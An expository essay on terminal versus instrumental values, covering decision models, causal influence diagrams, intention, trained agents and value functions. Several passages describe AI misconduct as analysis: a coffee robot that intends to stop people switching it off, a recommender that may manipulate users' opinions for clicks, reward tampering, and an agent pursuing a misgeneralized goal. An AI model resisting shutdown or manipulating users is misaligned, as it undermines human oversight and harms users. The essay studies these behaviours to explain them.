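# Whether a single terminal value excludes a rich structure of instrumental goals

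## What does it mean to have only one terminal value?

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps achieve something else. Philosophers, who call terminal values final ends, have drawn this distinction since Plato and Aristotle, and economists, decision theorists and AI researchers also rely on it. People appear to have many terminal values. Some imagined agents have exactly one, which raises the question of how varied their other goals could be.

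The best known of these imagined agents is the paperclip maximizer, whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described an early version, a superintelligence that wants only to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. He used it to argue that an artificial mind need not share human motives. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, defines the agent more exactly. The agent scores a possible future by adding up the seconds that each paperclip lasts over the lifetime of the universe.

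Arbital lists many things that an imaginary agent caring only about paperclips would pursue, including matter and energy, technology for colonizing galaxies, and the science needed to build that technology well. The opposing worry is that such an agent would have only a few aims, such as getting wire and bending machines, and that these would never change. Heylighen (2026) gives a recent version of this worry in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that a rigid goal which settles every decision is incompatible with an intelligence flexible enough for a complicated world, and that obsession with a single goal would confine an AI agent to "a very small niche application".

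This disagreement is partly about computing power, since Heylighen doubts that any physical agent could work out what its one goal requires. But much of it arises because people use the words "single" and "rich" in several senses without noticing.

### Chocolate and car keys

The everyday example that writers on AI tend to use comes from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in which someone wants chocolate. The supermarket has some, but to drive there they must get into the car, and to open the car door they need keys, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. They take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

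When someone picks up their keys, opens the door and drives off to get chocolate, those steps are instrumental goals, and they lose their point once they stop leading to chocolate. If the person simply enjoys chocolate, the enjoyment is a terminal value. A glossary entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many of these discussions take place, explains the difference in terms of cause and effect. An event's terminal value can be judged from the event alone, whatever happens afterwards, while its instrumental value depends on what actually follows or is expected to follow.

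Philosophers often arrive at the idea of a terminal value by repeatedly asking "why is that good?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) starts with helping people in need. Helping is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. The argument shows that a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but leaves open whether all of an agent's chains stop at the same value.

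*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which philosophers often conflate. The term "terminal value" belongs to the first contrast. Calling paperclips an agent's terminal value means that the agent wants them as an end, and implies nothing about whether paperclips are good.

### A small decision model

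The distinction between terminal and instrumental values is hard to state in plain English. Yudkowsky first tries defining terminal values as those that are desirable without regard to consequences. But he wants to save his sister's life for its own sake, and he would not save it if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish therefore depends on consequences, even though, intuitively, saving her is not just a means to something else.

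So he turns to a model with four parts:

- a list of possible outcomes, here *sister lives* and *sister dies*;
- a list of possible actions, here *give penicillin* and *don't*;
- a utility function, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how good it is by the agent's terminal values, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies;
- a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action. With penicillin the sister lives with probability 0.9, and without it 0.3.

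The agent then works out the expected utility of each action, meaning the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

The expected utility of giving penicillin is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the expected utility of not giving it is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, so it gives the penicillin. The black hole is no longer a problem, because an outcome in this model is a whole course of events. "She recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" is a separate outcome with its own low utility.

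Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. The agent has reason to use it only because the probability table links it to outcomes the agent values. Yudkowsky insists that utility, which outcomes have, and expected utility, which actions have, are different types, like whole numbers and text in a programming language. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do.

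A model this bare has no instrumental goals, because each action leads straight to an outcome with nothing in between. They reappear once the model includes the chain of events connecting actions to outcomes. The bare model does show that an agent's terminal values are found in its utility function, and that neither the list of actions nor the probability table affects how many there are. Tarsney (2025) draws the same distinction in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* There, an agent's final goals are its ranking of final outcomes, while expected utility maximization is an assumption about how it reasons from ends to means. This assumption is compatible with any ranking, including one that depends only on paperclips.

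In models of decisions over time, a reward is the number an agent receives at a single step for being in a given state, and a policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the reward function to express a person's terminal goals and ranks policies by their long-run average reward. A policy can be much more complex than the reward function. Even if the reward is zero in every state but one, the policy still has to specify what to do in all of them.

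### Two meanings of "single"

Suppose an agent likes both paperclips and stamps, and likes a paperclip twice as much as a stamp. One can describe it as having two terminal values, or as maximizing a single "combined function", 2 × paperclips + stamps. Both descriptions predict the same behavior. The agent has "one goal" in the second description, but only because the function adds its two values together.

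The paperclip maximizer has a single terminal value in a stronger sense. Its utility function has only one simple term (a "one-term function"), so it ranks two futures that score the same on paperclips as equally good, however much they differ otherwise.

Almost any well-ordered set of wants can be combined into a single function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with holidays. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam is given a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the person is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The person may love Cardiff for many unrelated reasons, and its single value on the scale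 reflects all of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such numbers exist, and that the person acts as if maximizing their expected value, exactly when the person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity). For any three options ranked in order, some lottery between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one (continuity). Any part that two lotteries share does not affect the choice between them (independence).

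Real people break these four conditions. Many prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that an agent that fails even one of the conditions, such as completeness, has no such representation. So not everyone has one utility function, but anyone whose preferences over risky outcomes meet all four conditions does, no matter how many things they care about.

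The phrase "only one terminal value" means even less if outcomes are defined more loosely. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how to describe any policy as maximizing some utility function. The function assigns 1 to whatever action the policy takes after a given history and 0 to every other action. Even an agent that twitches according to a fixed random table maximizes such a function perfectly.

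People easily switch between the two meanings, as a philosopher does in one of Yudkowsky's examples. The philosopher claims that everyone is ultimately selfish and cares only about their own states of mind, so a mother who helps her son does it for the happiness this gives her. You reply that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. The philosopher began by claiming that the mother's utility function had one term, her own state of mind, but ended by claiming only that she took the action with the highest expected utility, which is true of every agent in the model, whatever it wants.

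Yudkowsky's own terminology contributed somewhat to the confusion. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he recalls using the word "supergoal" for whatever an AI system steers towards. He meant "super" as in "parent", the node in a diagram from which other goals descend, but some readers took it to mean a single grand principle and went looking for one. He answers that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values, so far as people have them, need a very long description.

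The best test of whether a value is simple is probably the length of its description. Without such a test, one could rename 2 × paperclips + stamps the "stationery score" and call it a single term. This would matter little with two items, but a single name for everything a human being cares about would stand for an enormously long definition and wouldn't make those values any simpler. The difference between one term and several is therefore a matter of degree, though the paperclip maximizer is clearly at the single-term end.

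The puzzle is interesting only if "one terminal value" means a function with one term. If it meant a function that combines several terms, a person who loved her children, her garden and the truth, and who traded them off consistently, would have one terminal value, and nobody would expect her life to be monotonous for that reason.

### Four meanings of "rich"

Calling an agent's goals rich may mean only that it has many of them. The trip for chocolate already involves finding keys, opening a door, driving a car along a road and reaching a shop. According to LessWrong's article on the complexity of human values, the single desire to survive leads to innumerable actions and subgoals.

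Or they may mean that the goals change with circumstances, as the keys did when the radio reported the earthquake. This is independent of how many goals there are. A machine could run through ten thousand fixed subgoals in the same order every day. An animal could have only three goals at a time but change them often.

The goals may also constrain one another, so that the agent cannot settle on one without adjusting the rest. Heylighen describes such a case when discussing the obstacles a paperclip maximizer would have to remove. If it replaces wooden parts with metal ones to keep out termites, it increases the risk of rust. If it replaces the metal with concrete, it has to deal with concrete rot. He offers this as a reason to expect such an agent to be overwhelmed by calculation, but it is also an example of subgoals that conflict even though they all serve to increase the number of paperclips.

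In the remaining sense, an agent's values are rich if it values many things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's well-known list of such things, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A one-term utility function excludes this kind of richness by definition, however many instrumental goals the agent has. A paperclip maximizer might build observatories and learn physics because physics helps it make paperclips, but it would be indifferent between that future and one with no physics and exactly as many paperclips, lasting just as long.

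The claim that an agent pursues many things is therefore different from the claim that it values many things for their own sake, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second. LessWrong's glossary entry points out that adding up the goals in a plan may count the same value several times. Someone who gets their keys and drives to buy chocolate is not pursuing three separate goods. Watching an agent's choices does not settle what it values for its own sake either. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but it sees the same choice in both.

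### Would a fitness maximizer starve?

Yudkowsky describes a mistake that comes from confusing the two claims. An agent might care only about inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. People sometimes argue that nobody could build such an agent, because it would starve without a separate terminal value for eating. On this view, anything an agent reliably does needs its own entry in the utility function, so an agent with a single entry would do very little.

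He replies by returning to the car example. People don't need a terminal value for opening car doors, because they open the door when they need to get in. Likewise, the fitness maximizer doesn't need a terminal value for eating. In the penicillin model, eating and not eating are both possible actions, and the agent chooses the one with the higher expected utility, as the brother does when he gives penicillin. An agent that stops eating dies early and leaves fewer descendants, so it eats when it is hungry and the food is safe.

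The mistake is easy to make, probably because the creatures we know best do have a separate drive to eat. Natural selection gave animals hunger and taste rather than leaving them to reason about descendants. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a berry because it tastes bitter, and so avoids a poison it knows nothing about. Yudkowsky agrees that humans work this way. He complains that people hear an account of evolved desires and conclude that humans are trying to maximize fitness, which he regards as the reverse of the truth. But the way evolution happened to build animals does not show that every agent must be built that way.

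The car-door reply works only if the agent can see how missing a meal could leave it with fewer descendants. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his model is not an efficient way to make decisions in the real world, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent too limited to see the connection might starve without some built-in hunger. The problem would then be its limited foresight, and a second terminal value would be one way to compensate.

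## How does one terminal value produce many instrumental goals?

The penicillin model has no instrumental goals because giving the drug leads directly to the sister living or dying. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives a more physical example, in which someone throws a rock that knocks an apple off a branch. The bare model includes only the action of throwing the rock and the outcome of the apple being on the ground. It leaves out the rock's flight and its impact on the branch.

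Instrumental goals reappear when someone tries to fill in the probability table. To work out how likely the apple is to fall, an agent has to know how rocks fly and what they do to branches, so it needs a network showing which events lead to which others. If the network is regular enough, some state B will usually lead to the outcome C, however B came about. The agent can then plan backwards by finding such a B and then an action that leads to it. For someone who wants chocolate, being in the car is one such B.

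### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers draw such networks as causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what a system trained to maximize some objective will try to influence. A diagram has three kinds of node:

- squares, called decision nodes, for the agent's choices;
- diamonds, called utility nodes, for the numbers whose expected total the agent maximizes;
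- circles, called chance nodes, for everything else in the model.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally affect the second, except that an arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. A full model also has a rule for each chance and utility node, which sets its value based on the nodes that point to it and on random factors. The decision node gets its rule only when the agent adopts a policy.

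Suppose we add two variables to the penicillin model: the amount of penicillin in the sister's blood, which affects whether she lives, and a needle mark on her arm, which affects no other variable. One path runs from the decision through the penicillin in her blood to her survival, and another runs from the decision to the needle mark and ends there.

The agent has reason to care about the first variable but not the second. Everitt and colleagues capture this difference with the idea of an *instrumental control incentive*. Imagine that the agent could choose how its decision affects one variable, X, separately from the decision's other effects. If that choice would make a difference to expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. More exactly, it has one if, under every optimal policy and for some alternative decision d,

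E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

where both averages take account of what the agent knows when it decides.

In the example, the best decision is to give the injection, which has an expected utility of 0.9. If the agent gives the injection but the penicillin in her blood stays at the level it would have had without it, her chance of living falls to 0.3. Because this is lower than 0.9, the agent has an incentive to control the penicillin level. If the agent gives the injection but it leaves no mark, expected utility is still 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to control the mark.

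Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's choice doesn't affect X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect utility. This criterion doesn't limit how many variables can lie on the paths to a single utility node.

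An earlier definition ignored the first half of the path, from the decision to the possible instrumental goal, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Their main example is a lecturer who cares about students' test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance could be an instrumental goal. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but it could not be an instrumental goal, because the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

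The criterion can also identify goals that a system's designers did not have in mind. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts to a user and whose utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Since opinions lie on a path to utility, the system may have reason to change them, for example by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Opinions would then no longer lie on a path to utility, so the system would still have a single objective but one fewer possible means to it.

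A path shows only that an instrumental goal is possible. If the sister had a resistant infection and a 0.3 chance of living with or without penicillin, the diagram would look the same, but the incentive would be gone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that one exists. The arrows also don't show which of two incentives is stronger, since that depends on the value of each means. Finally, the method requires the modeller to know what causes what.

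### Coffee beans, a burning garage and a spy

An incentive concerns what would help an agent that acts optimally. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which an agent acts, which is closer to the everyday idea of a goal. They build their definition in three steps.

The first version covers a single outcome. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

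Ward and colleagues apply this to a robot whose only utility comes from fetching coffee. It has to get beans, operate an espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If the beans were certain to be there, the robot could skip getting them and do just as well, so it intends to get the beans. The same reasoning applies to the other two steps, so the robot intends all three as well as the coffee, although only the coffee appears in its utility function.

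The definition excludes side effects, even those the agent foresees. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still want to light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect. In the diagram, it is a dead end like the needle mark.

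The second step deals with actions that have several reasons. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be worth the money. If just one of them were guaranteed whether or not she donated, she might still donate. So Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed, but not if only some of them were. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it belongs to no such set, so it does not count as intended.

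Alice may care about each of her three reasons separately, but an agent with one terminal value can also have several reasons for an action. A paperclip maximizer might build a railway to carry both ore and machines, when neither use alone would justify the steel.

The third step allows for chance. A spy can send signals to enemy submarines and wants to lead them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends the submarines to go east if the mines are in the east, and west if they are in the west. Ward and colleagues therefore define intention relative to a *setting*, which is one way the chance factors could turn out. If the signal never arrives and the submarines wander into the mines by luck, the spy did not intend that outcome, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

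The full condition compares the agent's policy, π, with some alternative, π′:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, at what π would have caused]

Suppose a spy signals east or west to submarines that always follow the signal, and mines are equally likely to be on either side. The spy's utility is 1 if the submarines reach the mines and 0 otherwise. The spy's policy of signalling the true side has an expected utility of 1, while always signalling east has an expected utility of 1/2. But if the submarines were guaranteed to go west whenever the mines were there, always signalling east would also have an expected utility of 1. Because this guarantee makes the alternative as good as the spy's policy and includes nothing superfluous, the spy intends the submarines to go west when the mines are west. By the same reasoning, a comparison with always signalling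 west shows that the spy intends them to go east when the mines are east. The spy therefore has opposite instrumental goals in the two settings, even though it has a single end and follows a single policy.

Intentions in this sense depend on the agent's own beliefs. Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He does not intend this death, because he does not know that the pedestrian is his uncle.

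Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same path criterion as instrumental control incentives. They also propose a way to detect an agent's intentions from its behavior: guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had mentioned a monkey.

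This test can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user. Ward and colleagues also consider that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for.

### How the number grows

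On both definitions, the number of instrumental goals depends largely on how many steps lie between the agent and what it wants. If a plan takes ten steps and each makes the next possible, all ten lie on the path to utility. Many steps also have steps of their own. *The AI alignment problem*, a forum post about planning, gives the example of "becoming rich", which a person can't simply do. A planner has to divide such a goal into subgoals, and those into further subgoals, until it reaches actions it can carry out. The post describes a hypothetical tree of goals with about 20 levels. If each goal split into only two, there would be more than a million goals below the top one.

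A plan that covers more contingencies also has more instrumental goals. The coffee robot may or may not find beans in the cupboard, and the machine may be working or broken, which makes four cases. In one, the robot only has to brew the coffee. In the others, it must also buy beans, repair the machine, or do both. Ten yes-or-no facts like these would make 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Many would call for the same steps, so there need not be 1,024 different sets of goals, but a good policy has to cover every case. The utility function would still be 1 for coffee and 0 for no coffee.

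The number of instrumental goals in a diagram depends on how finely one draws it. A modeller could represent getting beans with one node or with twenty, so an agent probably has no exact number of instrumental goals, though one can compare two situations at the same level of detail. A paperclip maximizer that got a paperclip whenever it pressed a nearby button would need very few means, while one with the same utility function that had to start from iron ore would need a great many.

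### Are instrumental goals only shortcuts?

Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans". A planner with limited time cannot examine every sequence of actions, so it works towards states that are usually worth reaching. He adds that the planner should drop this shortcut wherever it fails. For example, someone on the way to buy chocolate may want to get into a car, but would not tear the door off with a steam shovel to do so.

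This suggests that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no instrumental goals. It could list every possible sequence of actions, calculate the expected utility of each and take the best one, without setting subgoals such as getting its keys. An unlimited paperclip maximizer would then have one goal, and only agents with limited computing power would have a rich structure of instrumental goals beneath it.

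Under the causal definitions, the unlimited agent has many instrumental goals. Suppose its best plan includes mining ore. If the ore were certain to turn up anyway, the agent would choose a plan without the mining, so it intends to get the ore. The definitions compare policies and don't specify how the agent arrived at its own. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming any particular kind of agent, and allow that an agent might exploit a means to reward without advanced causal reasoning. Carey and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one can predict an agent's behavior, though imperfectly, by assuming only that it is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

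The two accounts count different things. Yudkowsky counts the intermediate states that a planner values while it plans, whereas Everitt, Ward and their colleagues count the events through which a decision produces what the agent ultimately values. An unlimited reasoner may value no intermediate states while planning, even though its decisions work through many such events. The reverse is also possible. Someone who hears about the earthquake and still drives to the supermarket out of habit treats the trip as valuable, although it no longer leads to chocolate.

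Yudkowsky's essay contains both ideas. He also locates instrumental values in the network structure of the agent's probabilities, and says that they change when its beliefs about the facts change. Even an unlimited reasoner needs such beliefs to judge whether a plan will work, but it can skip the extra step of planning backwards from C to B.

The causal count is more useful for deciding whether a single terminal value leaves room for many instrumental goals, because it depends on what the agent would do and what it would stop doing if circumstances changed. A paperclip maximizer that never thought of mining ore as a subgoal would dig up just as much ore. The computational count matters more to someone examining an agent's internals, where there may or may not be anything that corresponds to a subgoal.

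### Hide-and-seek and Sokoban

Experiments with trained agents provide evidence of both kinds. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena had walls, plus two ramps and three to nine boxes that the agents could move or lock in place. At each time step the hiders scored +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The agents earned nothing for using the boxes or ramps. An agent that strayed too far from the play area scored −10. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and everyone scored zero.

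Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams went through six strategies:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built anything.
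5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" to the shelter. The simulated physics let an agent move a box while standing on it.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The reward rule never changed during training, but locking ramps became worthwhile only once the seekers knew how to use them. Fewer strategies also appeared when the researchers varied the arena less from game to game. The penalty for leaving the area technically adds a second term to the objective, but that term doesn't explain the shelters.

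The hiders' behavior does not show whether they planned any of this. Training might have given them a habit of locking ramps even if nothing in the network represented a locked ramp as a step towards staying hidden. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it contains plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and it had no built-in explicit model of the game for looking ahead.

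The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network revised these routes as it went along, sometimes replacing an obvious but unworkable route with a longer one or switching a box to a different target. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move.

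Bush and colleagues then altered the network's plans directly. They built levels with a short path and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the agent would never take. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. When they altered the planned route for a box instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network therefore represents intermediate steps that guide its moves, though these are modest subgoals in one small game.

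Some networks are harder to steer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model navigating grid worlds. Probes could read information about the task from the model's internal activity, but changing that activity at a single layer did not reliably change its behavior.

Even a simple training reward does not guarantee that an agent has one terminal value, or that its terminal value matches the reward. Training uses the reward to adjust the agent, and the agent may come to want something else that usually accompanied the reward. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, getting the coin was not, by itself, the agent's reason for running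 right, because the agent did not change course even with a coin directly in front of it. Agents trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin.

One could test the hide-and-seek agents in a similar way, by removing the seekers in full view of the hiders and watching what the hiders did. If the hiders kept locking the ramps, they might be acting out of habit, or they might have come to value locked ramps for their own sake.

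## Why does the worth of a means change while the end stays the same?

The hiders in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had no use for a locked ramp until the seekers learned to climb ramps. The worth of most means similarly depends on what the agent already has, what else it could do, how much time remains and what it believes, all of which can change while the agent's terminal value stays the same. Models of decisions over time and economists' models of production both quantify that worth.

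### Reward and value

A state's reward covers only a single step. The *value function*, V(s), is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. A chess player scores nothing for a strong position in the middle of a game, but the position has a high value because it makes a win more likely.

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this link:

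V(s) = r(s) + max over actions a of [ sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of the next state if the agent takes the best action. If the process has no fixed end, modellers usually multiply the expected value of the next state by a number slightly below 1 to keep the total finite.

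Consider a game with five squares in a row and chocolate on the last. Reaching the chocolate earns a reward of 10 and ends the game, and the other squares earn nothing. The player moves one square at a time, and each move has a 0.9 probability of succeeding. If a move fails, the game ends. From the chocolate back to the first square, the values are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and about 6.56. Only one square has any reward, but all five have different values. A state can even have a negative reward and a high value. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, an agent must pass through such a state to reach a large reward.

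A forum post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), describes a longer game. A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that would take the number out of range does nothing. The score depends only on the final number, and in the simplest version it equals that number.

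Once the game is over, 50 is better than 25, but with one turn left, 25 is better, because the fourth operation turns it into 76, while the most a player can get from 50 is 52. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, and only the time left differs.

The scoring rule sets only the values at the end of the game, and every earlier value comes from the values one turn later. For example, the four operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so having 23 on turn five is worth as much as the best of those numbers on turn six. This relation holds whatever the final numbers are worth, so it would still link the values if the player wanted to finish on exactly 41, though the values themselves would differ. Much of the structure among the player's means therefore comes from the rules of the game, and a very simple goal can still have a complicated value function.

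### What is a car key worth?

To find out what something is worth as a means, one can compare the best an agent can expect with it and without it:

worth of the key = V(with the key) − V(without the key)

Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to someone who cares about nothing else. The car gets them to the shop with probability 0.9 and the bus with probability 0.5. Their expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the car key and 0.5 × 10 = 5 if they have to take the bus, so the key is worth 4.

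The key's worth can change while chocolate stays worth 10. If the bus improves until it also arrives with probability 0.9, they can expect 9 with or without the key, so the key is worth 0. If the bus drivers go on strike, the key is worth 9. If the shop is empty, they can expect 0 either way, so the key is again worth 0. An observer who saw them leave the key at home could not tell whether the buses had improved or the chocolate had run out.

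The worth of several means together often differs from the sum of their separate worths. To someone with no other way of getting to the shop, a car key alone is worth 9 and a bus ticket alone is worth 5. Together they are worth only 9, because the person will drive and not use the ticket.

In one sense, only the agent's situation has changed. If the rules of the world stay the same and the agent knows them, its value function is a fixed table, and the agent moves from one entry to another. For example, "key in pocket, buses running" and "key in pocket, buses on strike" are separate entries that can have different values. The table changes only if the rules change or the agent revises its beliefs about them.

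### Changing only the agent's beliefs

In the penicillin example from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the drug is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the brother. If he came to believe the probabilities were reversed, it would be worth −0.6 to him, and he would try just as hard to keep it away from his sister, because he would still want her to live.

An agent estimates the worth of a means from its beliefs, whether or not they are true. After the earthquake destroys the chocolate, the person with the car key keeps valuing the key until they hear the news on the radio. If the radio report were false, they would put the key away even though it could still help them. Someone who thought the report had a 50% chance of being true should value the key at 2, because the key adds 4 if the shop still has chocolate and 0 if it doesn't.

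Uncertainty can also make new things worth pursuing. Suppose this person has time for only one attempt, and could instead order a chocolate pizza that is worth as much to them as the chocolate and has a 60% chance of arriving. Driving to a shop that has a 50% chance of being out of chocolate has an expected value of 4.5, and ordering the pizza has an expected value of 6, so they order the pizza. If they phone the shop first, half the time they will learn that it has chocolate and drive there, expecting 9. The other half, they will order the pizza, expecting 6. The average is 7.5, so the phone call is worth 1.5 to them, but it would be worth nothing to someone who already knew whether the shop had chocolate.

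According to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), an agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't use a value function over states, and its uncertainty opens up new possibilities, such as leaving information in the world for later use. The usual remedy is to assign values to the agent's beliefs about the state instead. A shopping list, for example, is a means that only an agent with limited information or memory would need.

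Few agents can calculate a value function exactly, so most estimate it. A program learning noughts and crosses can start by giving every unfinished position a value of 0.5. After each move, it shifts the value of the earlier position slightly towards that of the later one. Winning is still all that counts in its thousandth game, but by then it will rate many positions very differently. People also pick up such estimates from one another. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of someone who hears that broccoli is healthy and starts to value it more. The same process can go wrong, since a catchy idea can lead people to value spreading it even if doing so serves none of their ends.

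Two people with the same end can favor opposite policies because they expect different results. Someone who thinks banning guns would reduce crime will support a ban, and someone who thinks it would increase crime will oppose it, though both may want less crime. Yudkowsky complains that people in such arguments often conclude that their opponents are sociopaths. A difference in instrumental goals is weak evidence of a difference in terminal values, and a change in one agent's instrumental goals is also weak evidence that its terminal values have changed.

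### Steel and machine-hours

Many means come in quantities, so it is useful to ask how much value one more unit would add. Economists call this amount the *shadow price*, and a resource can have one even if nobody buys or sells it. If V(x) is the most value an agent can get from a stock x of some resource, the shadow price is the slope of V at x.

Consider a factory whose owner wants only boxes of paperclips. It has two ways of making them:

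- process A makes one box from 1 unit of steel and 2 machine-hours;
- process B makes one box from 2 units of steel and 1 machine-hour.

The factory has 12 units of steel and 12 machine-hours. If it makes a boxes by process A and b boxes by process B, and fractions of a box are allowed, its problem is to

maximize a + b

subject to a + 2b ≤ 12 (steel), 2a + b ≤ 12 (machine-hours), a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

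This is a *linear program*, because the objective and the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. The best plan makes 4 boxes by each process, or 8 in all. No plan can do better, because multiplying each of the first two limits by 1/3 and adding them gives a + b ≤ 8.

Those multipliers are the shadow prices. Each unit of steel and each machine-hour is worth 1/3 of a box. With a thirteenth unit of steel, the factory could make 11/3 boxes by process A and 14/3 by process B, for a total of 8⅓.

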